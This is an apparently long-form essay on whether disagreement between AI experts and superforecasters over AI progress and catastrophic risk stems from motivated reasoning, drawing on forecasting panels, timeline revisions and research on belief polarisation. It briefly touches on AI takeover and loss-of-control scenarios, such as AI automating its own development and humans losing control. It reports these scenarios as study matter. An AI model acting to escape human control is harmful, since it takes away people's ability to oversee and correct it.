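The climate questions suggest another explanation. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the two groups' median predictions were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively.

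Superforecasters therefore expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. A general habit of expecting little change would produce this pattern without any special feelings about AI. It doesn't explain why both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but wishful thinking might, since most people would welcome cheap clean hydrogen.

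Expecting little change is usually a good policy. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. People who rely on base rates (how often similar things have happened before) will do well on such questions and badly when a technology suddenly improves. Deciding what counts as similar also leaves some room for motivated reasoning. For example, a forecaster predicting whether AI would win a mathematics olympiad could have focused on the fact that it had never won one, or on its years of rising scores on other tests.

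The wording of a question can also make a forecast look worse than it was. Forecasters were asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad, but the institute counted gold-level performance as a win. Forecasters who imagined an AI officially competing against the students might have given a lower probability. They were also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, a question due to resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, but their answers depend on Bostrom's standards as well as on the technology.

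A contributor to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected more generally that explaining the gap between the groups by motivated reasoning is too easy to reverse. One can say that superforecasters play down AI risk because they like technology, or that experts play it up because their careers depend on it, and tell similar stories about nuclear war or climate change. The contributor accepts that motivated reasoning may play some part but wants further evidence. The direction of people's errors would be better evidence if someone had predicted it from the motive in advance.

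### How a panel responded to a year of progress

How people respond to a surprise may reveal more than their original mistake. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds, a sign that they take the survey seriously.

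In the first survey, the panel forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The panel answered the same question again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

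| Group | Average level expected, summer 2025 | Average level expected, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. People determined to defend a low forecast would not have done that. The changes were small, though. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more. Some of those large movements may be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer to a complicated question nine months later.

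The panel may still be underestimating AI. In the same survey, members forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. An AI system's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the system completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both forecasts therefore left less than half an hour of further growth for the remaining seven months.

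By 2026, superforecasters did not expect slower progress than experts. The survey asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. Because the question was new, the answers can't show whether either group had changed its mind. The definition of AGI was also demanding, requiring an AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

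Questions about what a panel will later agree on are easy to misread. An early LEAP question asked what share of panelists would eventually choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events up to 2030. Expecting 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of the results after readers pointed out this error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

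### Timelines that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, regularly publishes forecasts, usually called timelines, of when AI will reach certain abilities. It became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. In a note added later, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

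The forecasts have changed several times since then. The project has used more than one milestone, so the table shows which one each forecast refers to.

| Date of revision | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coding and superintelligence | Later; Kokotajlo now says "around 2030" |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
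| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Kokotajlo's median moves from about the end of 2028 to 2027 |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the first revision as a delay of about three years. That overstates how far the forecasters moved, because it compares the date in the scenario with the later forecasts. Kokotajlo said at the time that his group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 and were now "a bit longer still". Still, the group published a revision that went against the dramatic prediction that had made it famous. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the dates earlier, opens with a reminder that the forecasters had promised to update in both directions.

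In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. They conceded that some predictions had failed, including one that China would consolidate its AI projects. But they graded their own work, and the result depended on which measures they included and how they combined them.

They also acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the numbers for their model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Eli Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version before he chose some of his numbers. Three methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so his general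 expectations about AI could have produced the agreement.

The question also changed slightly. From August, the group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. Earlier editions were unclear about this, so the new assumption may explain part of the difference between editions.

The largest revision came after METR estimated, in a report of 5 November, that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI itself. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately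 slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

Such a large change can be reasonable when something happens that was very unlikely under a model. There are also possible motives for it, since the new forecast makes the 2025 scenario look prescient and supports the group's call for a pause in AI development. But Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry" about the forecast, which suggests that he would have preferred to be wrong.

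Zvi makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on the reaction to the report. He says people were too slow to react and "should have made a lot of these updates months ago," because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

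The AI Futures Project's revisions offer a rough check on Zvi's complaint. Forecasters who expect to shorten their timelines next month should shorten them now, so a long run of revisions in one direction is a sign that they are reacting too slowly. The project has shortened its timelines three times in a row, after lengthening them in the revision before. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time. The record is too short to show either slow updating or a consistent lean towards alarm.

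### When the two sides see different evidence

An event is a fair test of whether forecasters revise their views only if they can all see the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", and even Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is very worried about the near future, called for much more concrete evidence. Readers who trust METR have more reason to change their minds after reading the report than readers who don't, so disagreement about it is weak evidence of motivated reasoning on either side.

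Other forecasters look at different data. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much less ability than METR's tests or the 2025 scenario would suggest. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either the tests or the scenario had implied. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't released figures of the same detail and quality.

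Both sides could be right about the tasks they are looking at. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research admits to a large error. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. These figures imply that AI can handle easily checked tasks some 40 to 60 times as long as the typical internal ones. The choice of which tasks to measure can therefore make progress look astonishing or disappointing, and people could make that choice for good or bad reasons.

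### Faster progress and the risk of catastrophe

All these revisions are to forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how much it will change society, not to estimates of risk. No published panel appears to have asked the same experts for risk estimates before and after the advances of 2025 and 2026. The AI Impacts surveys drew on different people each time. LEAP asked about catastrophe in May and June 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives no earlier answers from the same panelists.

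Public statements are a poor guide to whether forecasters have revised their views, because people use the same phrases to mean different things. After the METR report, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

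The LEAP answers do show how the panel connects progress with risk. The median expert gave a 2% chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and thinks slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. If they raise their probability of rapid progress fivefold, from 10% to 50%, their overall risk estimate only about doubles, from 2.8% to 6%.

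The same reasoning limits how far surprises should move a sceptic. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Even if news of rapid progress multiplied that estimate by five, it would be 1.9%, still below the median AI expert's original 3%. Sceptics who think that people will keep control of powerful AI, or that killing everyone is very hard, can therefore take every surprise seriously and still consider extinction unlikely.

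The superforecasters on the panel seem to think AI could do serious harm. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among the experts.

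## Could the experts disagree this much without motivated reasoning?

Researchers have shown that people with no preferred answer can move further apart after hearing the same information, so two experts who do this after hearing the same news about AI are not necessarily engaging in motivated reasoning. A 1979 experiment on the death penalty did a lot to popularise the view that at least one person in such a case heard what they wanted to hear, but researchers have since criticised how the experimenters measured people's views.

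### The death-penalty experiment

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. After seeing a study's main result, students rated how far it had changed their views. They then read about its methods, some criticisms and its authors' replies, judged its quality, and rated the change in their views again. All the ratings ran from −8 to +8.

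| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | +1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in belief that the death penalty deters, after both studies | +1.4 | −1.8 |

Each side preferred the study that agreed with it and said it had become surer of its original view. But when the students had seen only a study's main result, both groups reported moving in the direction it pointed, though less far if it went against them. Once they had read the details and criticisms, each group reported moving towards its own side, even after the study that contradicted it. The extra detail may have given them more to object to.

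Lord and colleagues accepted that the students could reasonably judge the unwelcome study more harshly, just as it is reasonable to be suspicious of a report of a herbal cure for cancer. But they criticised the students for then treating the study they trusted as a new reason for the belief that had led them to trust it.

The main criticism of the experiment is that the students reported their own change of view. A supporter who has just written down everything wrong with the opposing study may report becoming more supportive just to restate their position. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found polarisation over the death penalty using this kind of self-report. Replications that compared the attitudes people reported before and after seeing the evidence have not found it.

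In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao distinguished two easily confused changes. Some people move from a moderate view to an extreme one, while others move from neutral to moderate. Kuhn and Lao found that the first change was "real but infrequent" after people read mixed evidence.

The original experiment also had no comparison group. All the students read one study on each side, so Lord and colleagues couldn't check whether supporters who read two studies against deterrence would have become less supportive.

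The same caution applies to AI forecasters. Someone who posts that a new report has made them more worried is reporting their own change of view, just as the students did. Two dated estimates from the same person are better evidence of a change.

### How unbiased people can move apart

Even if the students did polarise, they may not have been biased. Under Bayes' rule, if two people differ only in how likely they think something is, the same evidence will always move them in the same direction. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that the evidence can move them in opposite directions if they also differ about something else that affects it.

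Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between two players, Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They can disagree in this way without either of them favouring Smith or Jones.

Jern and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the death-penalty results. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but gives only a 20% chance that most experts think so. Suppose also that 90% of studies reach the correct conclusion when the experts are right, but that when they are wrong, their bias makes studies equally likely to come out either way. Two studies then have a 50% chance of contradicting each other if the experts are wrong, and an 18% chance if they are right. A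 supporter who sees two studies conflict therefore has more reason to think that the experts are wrong and the death penalty works, and becomes about 88% sure that it does. The confidence of an opponent with the opposite beliefs falls from 20% to about 12%.

Jern and colleagues argue only that the results can't rule out that the students reasoned like this, so the results alone don't show irrationality. They also simulated pairs of unbiased people with randomly chosen beliefs, in situations where a third factor could affect the evidence. The pair's beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the type of situation. Unbiased people can therefore polarise without carefully chosen numbers, though most pairs in these simulations did not.

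Jern and colleagues tested whether real people behave this way by giving 417 online participants a medical puzzle about four invented diseases in two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was among patients with the same symptoms. Participants judged which class of disease a patient had, saw two test results that contradicted each other, and judged again.

In one version, the first result pointed to a common disease in the likelier class and the second to a rare disease in the other class. The second result was probably a mistake, so participants should have become surer of their first answer. When the researchers prompted them to consider which test was more accurate, 43% became surer, compared with 22% of participants who saw two results that cancelled out. In another version, where participants should have become less sure, 63% became less sure, compared with 39% of those whose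 results cancelled out.

Many participants didn't follow Bayes' rule, and without the prompt, the most common response in the first version was to become less sure. But people were more likely to strengthen their original view when they had good reason to. About a fifth became surer when the two results cancelled out. Presumably nobody had strong feelings about an invented disease, so even unjustified confidence doesn't always come from a wish to reach a particular answer.

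### An AI incident followed by a pause

An older experiment by Scott Plous is closer to the debate about AI. He gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Both groups became more certain of their original views on whether nuclear power is safe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected occasional breakdowns even in a safe industry and paid attention to the successful containment, while opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger.

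The same could happen when an AI company discloses a serious incident and pauses its work. Imagine two forecasters, Mira and Tom, who both give a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. They also agree on how likely such an incident and pause would be in each of four possible situations.

| | If the risk is high | If the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions correct failures | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Institutions do not correct failures | 0.4 | 0.2 |

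The numbers are invented, but they have a rationale. If institutions work well, a company that finds a problem and stops is a sign that the system is under control, and any serious danger would probably come from failures nobody notices. If institutions work badly, a pause offers little reassurance, and incidents are mainly a sign that the technology is dangerous.

Mira and Tom disagree only about institutions. Mira thinks there is a 90% chance that they correct failures, and Tom thinks there is a 10% chance. For simplicity, both treat this as independent of how high the risk is. Mira calculates how likely the news was in each case:

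If the risk is high: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22

If the risk is low: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38

Her new estimate is (0.1 × 0.22) / (0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.38), or about 6%. Tom's two likelihoods are the other way round, so his new estimate is (0.1 × 0.38) / (0.1 × 0.38 + 0.9 × 0.22), or about 16%.

Mira and Tom started with the same estimate, saw the same event and used the same table, but Tom's estimate is now more than twice Mira's. A second incident and pause, independent of the first, would move Mira's estimate to about 4% and Tom's to about 24%, and more news of the same kind would widen the gap further.

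Evidence about institutions would help much more. If Mira and Tom learned for certain after the first incident that institutions correct failures, they would both put the risk at about 5%. If they learned that institutions don't, they would both put it at about 18%. Their views on institutions are therefore a crux, though an argument between them might seem to be about how dangerous AI is.

Real forecasters disagree in similar ways. LeCun thinks the incidents of 2026 were entirely preventable, so they alarm him much less than they alarm someone who doubts that anyone will prevent the next ones. But the example of Mira and Tom can't show that such assumptions are free of wishful thinking. Mira might trust institutions because she works for one, and Tom might distrust them because his friends do.

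### Changes of mind that people can predict

Some polarisation is harder to explain this way. Before the news, Mira thinks there is about a 36% chance of an incident followed by a pause, which would lower her estimate to 6%. If nothing happens, her estimate would rise to about 12%, because an event she associates with low risk didn't happen. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is her starting estimate of 10%, so as a standard Bayesian she can't expect to move in a particular direction.

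In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can often disagree this much without motivated reasoning. He gives the example of G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen had no opinion on a certain question in the philosophy of language, but most students at Oxford took one side and most at Harvard took the other, so he could guess which view he would come to hold in each place. A graduate choosing between an AI safety institute and a job at an AI company may be able to make the same kind of guess about their future risk estimate.

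People can also predict that their opinions will come in bundles. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst imagines a student, Nathan, who has no firm views on abortion or guns and sees no connection between the two questions. Nathan knows that most people who get involved in American politics adopt either both Republican answers or both Democratic ones. He can therefore expect to become more confident that the two answers go together, though he doesn't know which pair he will choose. Dorst argues that standard Bayesian models can't account for this. The AI debate has weaker bundles, such as Field's tool and agent views.

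Dorst's explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, so a reasonable person can be unsure how to respond to it. For example, someone might have to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If they find a word, they know the answer, but if they don't, they can't be sure whether there is no word or they missed it.

Suppose half the puzzles have a solution and a player finds half of those solutions. By the usual calculation, a player who fails should lower their confidence that there is a solution from 50% to 33%. Dorst argues that a player who is unsure how strongly a failure counts as evidence can reasonably stay closer to 50%. If their confidence falls only to 45%, their average confidence across all puzzles is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 45%, or about 59%. Each search makes the player better informed on average, but a long series of searches leaves them too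 confident that most puzzles have solutions.

Research on AI risk could work in the same way. A safety researcher who spends years looking for ways safeguards might fail gets clear evidence when they find one, but only ambiguous evidence when they don't. An engineer who looks for ways to fix failures gets clear evidence in the opposite direction when a fix works. Both could learn a lot, and their views could still drift apart in directions they might have predicted.

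However, Dorst's defence of people's rationality doesn't show that they have no directional goals. He accepts most of the psychological evidence that people adopt their friends' beliefs and become entrenched in them, and disputes only that this must be irrational. Experts may still decide what to look for based on what they hope to find.

### What podcast guests disagree about

If experts disagree because they hold different background assumptions, those assumptions should appear in their arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for them in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used AI models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and to split each argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their answers and made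 the final decision.

The models sorted premises into five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. They also added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed. For example, Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence assumes that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and asked whether one person could consistently hold both. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the answer was no. The models then looked for the premises on which the two arguments clashed, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved another disagreement.

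| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | A perpetual motion machine is impossible | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |

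Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of the premises. Guests mentioned facts most often, but facts' share of the root disagreements was only half their share of the premises. Value judgements made up 11%, and definitions the small remainder. The 11% overstates the moral conflict, because Koçak and colleagues included disputes about what counts as good evidence in that category.

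Neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy thought extinction would be acceptable. Their disagreement stemmed from three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether people's past success in coping with new technology is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance. Their disagreement about gradual improvement led to four others, including one over whether developers can build in reliable obedience.

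The labels involve some judgement. The models classed the third root as a disagreement about facts, although the two men were disputing what the past implies about the future. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check did not cover how the models classified disagreements. Still, the result agrees with that of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

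None of this rules out motivated reasoning. Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasoning that guests expressed, which they stress may differ from the private reasoning behind the guests' opinions. Few people would say on a podcast that they believe in a catastrophe because their friends do. On Kunda's account, a motivated guest would also want a persuasive case, and so would talk about causes and forecasts too.

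Causal claims and forecasts about superintelligence are also harder to check than current facts, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning would therefore probably cause the most disagreement on the same questions as honest differences in theory.

### Who chooses to work on AI safety

Selection could produce a large gap between groups even if nobody's reasoning was biased. A reader of Dorst's post made this point about politics, where liberals may be more likely to go to college in the first place.

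Imagine 1,000 computer science graduates, of whom 900 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 100 put it at 20%. If 1% of the unworried graduates and 20% of the worried ones go into AI safety, the field will have nine unworried members and 20 worried ones, with an average estimate of about 14%. The average among the other graduates will be about 2.6%. The two averages are far apart, although no one has changed their mind or learned anything about the risk.

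Forecasters who become very worried about AI may also leave to work on safety, which lowers the average level of worry among those who remain. Worried people may avoid jobs at AI companies, or take them to try to make the companies safer.

Selection doesn't show which group is right. The graduates who chose safety work might have understood the problem better than their classmates, or they might have been too influenced by science fiction. Their reasoning could also become biased after they joined, because someone who picks a career for good reasons can still find it hard to admit later that those reasons no longer hold.

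### What each side stands to gain

Critics of AI safety argue that researchers in the field need the risk to be high, because they would lose their funding, their status and perhaps their jobs if everyone decided that AI was harmless. One reply is that people with these skills could make more money elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt that they chose the career for money, but it is a weaker response to the concern that they now have something to lose.

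People make the opposite accusation against AI developers, that they play down the risk because their profits and reputations might suffer if the public thought their products could kill everyone. But a company's interests can also explain why it would raise the alarm, as in LeCun's complaint that executives talk up their products.

With a little imagination, one can find a motive for almost any estimate.

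| Who gives the estimate | Possible motive for a high estimate | Possible motive for a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researcher | It makes their work seem important | It suggests that their work is succeeding, and lets them look forward to the benefits of AI |
| Scientist at an AI company | It makes the product seem powerful | It discourages regulation and lets them feel good about their job |
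| Superforecaster | It wins the respect of people who worry about AI | It protects a reputation for not falling for dramatic stories |

Stories like these are useful only if they lead to predictions that could fail. For example, if owning company shares makes people less worried, employees' risk estimates should fall after they receive shares and rise after they sell them. No published study seems to have tracked AI researchers' estimates before and after such changes.

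The available evidence is mixed. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than other guests when discussing the same topics. This could be because working in industry makes people play down the risk, or because worried people avoid industry jobs. However, Samuel Marks has remarked that senior people at AI companies tend to be more concerned. They usually have the most to lose financially, so if financial interest alone determined people's views, we would expect them to be less concerned.

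### Employees who speak against their financial interest

Some people seem to act against their own interests, as Jacob Coxon did by leaving Anthropic before his shares vested. In 2026, other laboratory employees asked for slower development, which could make their companies less valuable.

These cases count against the idea that people who warn about AI are only trying to sell it. They are also stronger evidence of sincerity than a warning that involves no sacrifice. But sincerity doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because people who reason their way to a conclusion they want usually believe it.

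The size of the sacrifice can also be misleading. Shares that pay off over many years are worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe before then, so leaving early may be more a result of the belief than an independent test of it. Calling for slower development may also suit a leading company, since it might find it easier to stay ahead if every company had to slow down.

A few public resignations can't show what most employees think, because people who leave with a warning about extinction make the news and unworried people who stay until their shares vest do not. A fairer comparison would include everyone at the company whose shares were about to vest, using risk estimates collected before they decided whether to leave.

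## Does need for closure predict who becomes polarised?

Need for closure is the desire for a firm answer of any kind. In theory, a strong need for closure could push two forecasters apart even if neither favoured a particular answer at first.

Nobody appears to have measured need for closure among AI experts, and the evidence from students, smokers, political experts and other groups is mixed. People with a high need for closure often hold on to an opinion once they have one, but there is less evidence that opposing groups of such people move further apart.

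### Seizing and freezing

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski developed the main theory of need for closure. In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) trace its effects to two tendencies. Urgency is the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, and permanence is the inclination to keep that answer as long as possible. They call the resulting behaviours "seizing" and "freezing".

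A strong desire for certainty makes people easy to influence before they have formed an opinion and hard to influence afterwards. When they meet an unfamiliar question, they seize on whatever answer is available, such as a number in a headline or the opinion of a confident colleague. Once they have an answer, new information threatens to make them unsure again, so they stop looking for it or find reasons to dismiss it.

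*Motivated thinking*, a review of research on motivation and reasoning, groups the wish for a clear decision with the wish for accuracy because neither favours a specific conclusion. But a person who wants to be accurate has a reason to keep looking after finding an answer.

Someone who has frozen on an answer may be hard to tell apart from someone who wanted that answer all along. The difference is that the first person's answer depends on which argument they met first. A newcomer with a high need for closure should end up a sceptic if they first read an essay by a sceptic, and worried if they first read one by a safety researcher. Someone who wants AI to be harmless should resist the safety researcher's essay whenever they read it.

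Need for closure is partly a stable trait, but noise, tiredness, time pressure and rewards for being closed-minded can all increase it. A researcher might therefore be more closed-minded when an interviewer demands a number at the end of a long day than when writing a paper. A questionnaire completed on a quiet morning wouldn't show this difference.

### The 1993 persuasion experiments

Kruglanski, Webster and Klem tested both halves of the theory in *Motivated Resistance and Openness to Persuasion in the Presence or Absence of Prior Information* (1993). They asked students to act as jurors in a lawsuit. Some students first received a legal analysis that pointed towards a verdict, and others did not. Each student then discussed the case with a partner. The researchers ran a noisy printer in the room to raise some students' need for closure.

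Students who had read the analysis were harder to persuade in the noisy room than in the quiet one, while students who hadn't read it were easier to persuade in the noisy room. When their need for closure was high, students who already had an opinion wanted a partner they could persuade, and those who didn't wanted a persuasive one.

Noise may distract people as well as making them want to finish. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they measured need for closure with a questionnaire, which makes distraction a less likely explanation.

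The experiments differ greatly from the debate about AI. The students had known about the lawsuit for a few minutes, nobody's career depended on the verdict, and the informed students had read just one document that the uninformed ones had not. An AI researcher's opinion may rest on 20 years of work, which could give them good reasons to resist a stranger's argument whatever their need for closure.

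### What the theory implies for AI risk

If the results carry over, need for closure should make newcomers to the debate easier to sway and experts harder to move. It shouldn't favour either camp, because which one a person joins would depend on whose arguments they met first. Need for closure could therefore matter a great deal without correlating with people's risk estimates.

In a hypothetical example, four newcomers all put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. Each reads one worrying essay and one reassuring essay. At full weight, the worrying essay adds 1.5 to a reader's log-odds and the reassuring one subtracts 1.5. Readers with a low need for closure give both essays full weight. Readers with a high need for closure give full weight to the first essay they read but only a fifth of that to the second.

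| Need for closure | First essay | Estimate after one essay | Estimate after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worrying | 19% | 5% |
| Low | Reassuring | 1.2% | 5% |
| High | Worrying | 19% | 15% |
| High | Reassuring | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The two readers with a high need for closure started with the same estimate and read the same two essays, but one's estimate is now more than nine times the other's. They have polarised without wanting different answers. The numbers are invented, and real readers may forget the first essay or give more weight to the most recent one.

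If freezing makes the two readers discount all new evidence equally, they will keep disagreeing but won't move further apart in log-odds. To polarise again, they would have to discount only the evidence that goes against their view. Suppose they each see two more reports, one that should add 1 to their log-odds and one that should subtract 1. If each gives full weight to the report that supports their view and a fifth of that weight to the other, the worried reader will go from 15% to 28%, and the sceptic will go from 1.6% to 0.7%.

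The 1993 experiments are evidence of resistance to persuasion, which is enough to explain why a disagreement lasts. They don't show that people with opposing views move further apart. The distinction matters for AI experts because there is better evidence that their disagreement has lasted than that it has grown.

Where people work could strengthen the effect. Kossowska, Dragon and Bukowski (2014), in *When need for closure leads to positive attitudes*, cite research showing that people with a high need for closure rely more on their group's consensus when they make judgements. If two newcomers with a high need for closure joined an AI safety institute and a company full of sceptics, each would then adopt the local view quickly and keep it. This would look like group loyalty, but the newcomers might only have wanted a settled answer.

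At Soares's talk at Harvard, the audience members who knew least changed their views most. This broadly fits the theory, but it also fits almost any account in which new arguments have more effect on people who haven't heard them. Need for closure improves the explanation only if it predicts which newcomers change their views and which experts don't, and nobody measured it at that event.

### Tetlock's hedgehogs and foxes

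The closest evidence from experts comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Almost 300 experts made almost 30,000 predictions. For each question, Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as slow, moderate or fast economic growth. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could check the predictions against what happened.

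Tetlock also gave the experts a questionnaire about how they thought. Some questions came from the need-for-closure scale, and others asked about their taste for simple explanations of politics. He named the two ends of the resulting scale after an old saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one great thing. A Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of one of his talks describes hedgehogs as people who confidently extend one grand theory into many domains, and foxes as people who distrust grand theories, make tentative forecasts and adjust their ideas to events.

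Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives hedgehogs a skill score of −0.025, slightly worse than the −0.01 for "chimps", Tetlock's name for a strategy that gives every outcome the same probability. Forecasters' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their political beliefs did. Whether they were on the left or the right made no significant difference, and optimism about human potential, which Tetlock measured on a "doomster–boomster" scale, had only a weak effect. Moderates generally did somewhat better than extremists on all these measures.

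The effect of expertise is the finding most relevant to AI risk. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts, and hedgehogs who knew more about the subject did worse than those who knew less. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that such experts use their knowledge "very selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions". If hedgehogs with opposing theories all become more extreme as they learn more, the best-informed will be the furthest apart. Kahan's well-known surveys found the same pattern among the public, but here it appears among professionals, and only among those with the hedgehog style of thinking.

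According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, Tetlock found that extreme opinions were a serious handicap for hedgehogs but a slight advantage for foxes. So an extreme estimate of AI risk doesn't by itself show that the person who gave it is a hedgehog.

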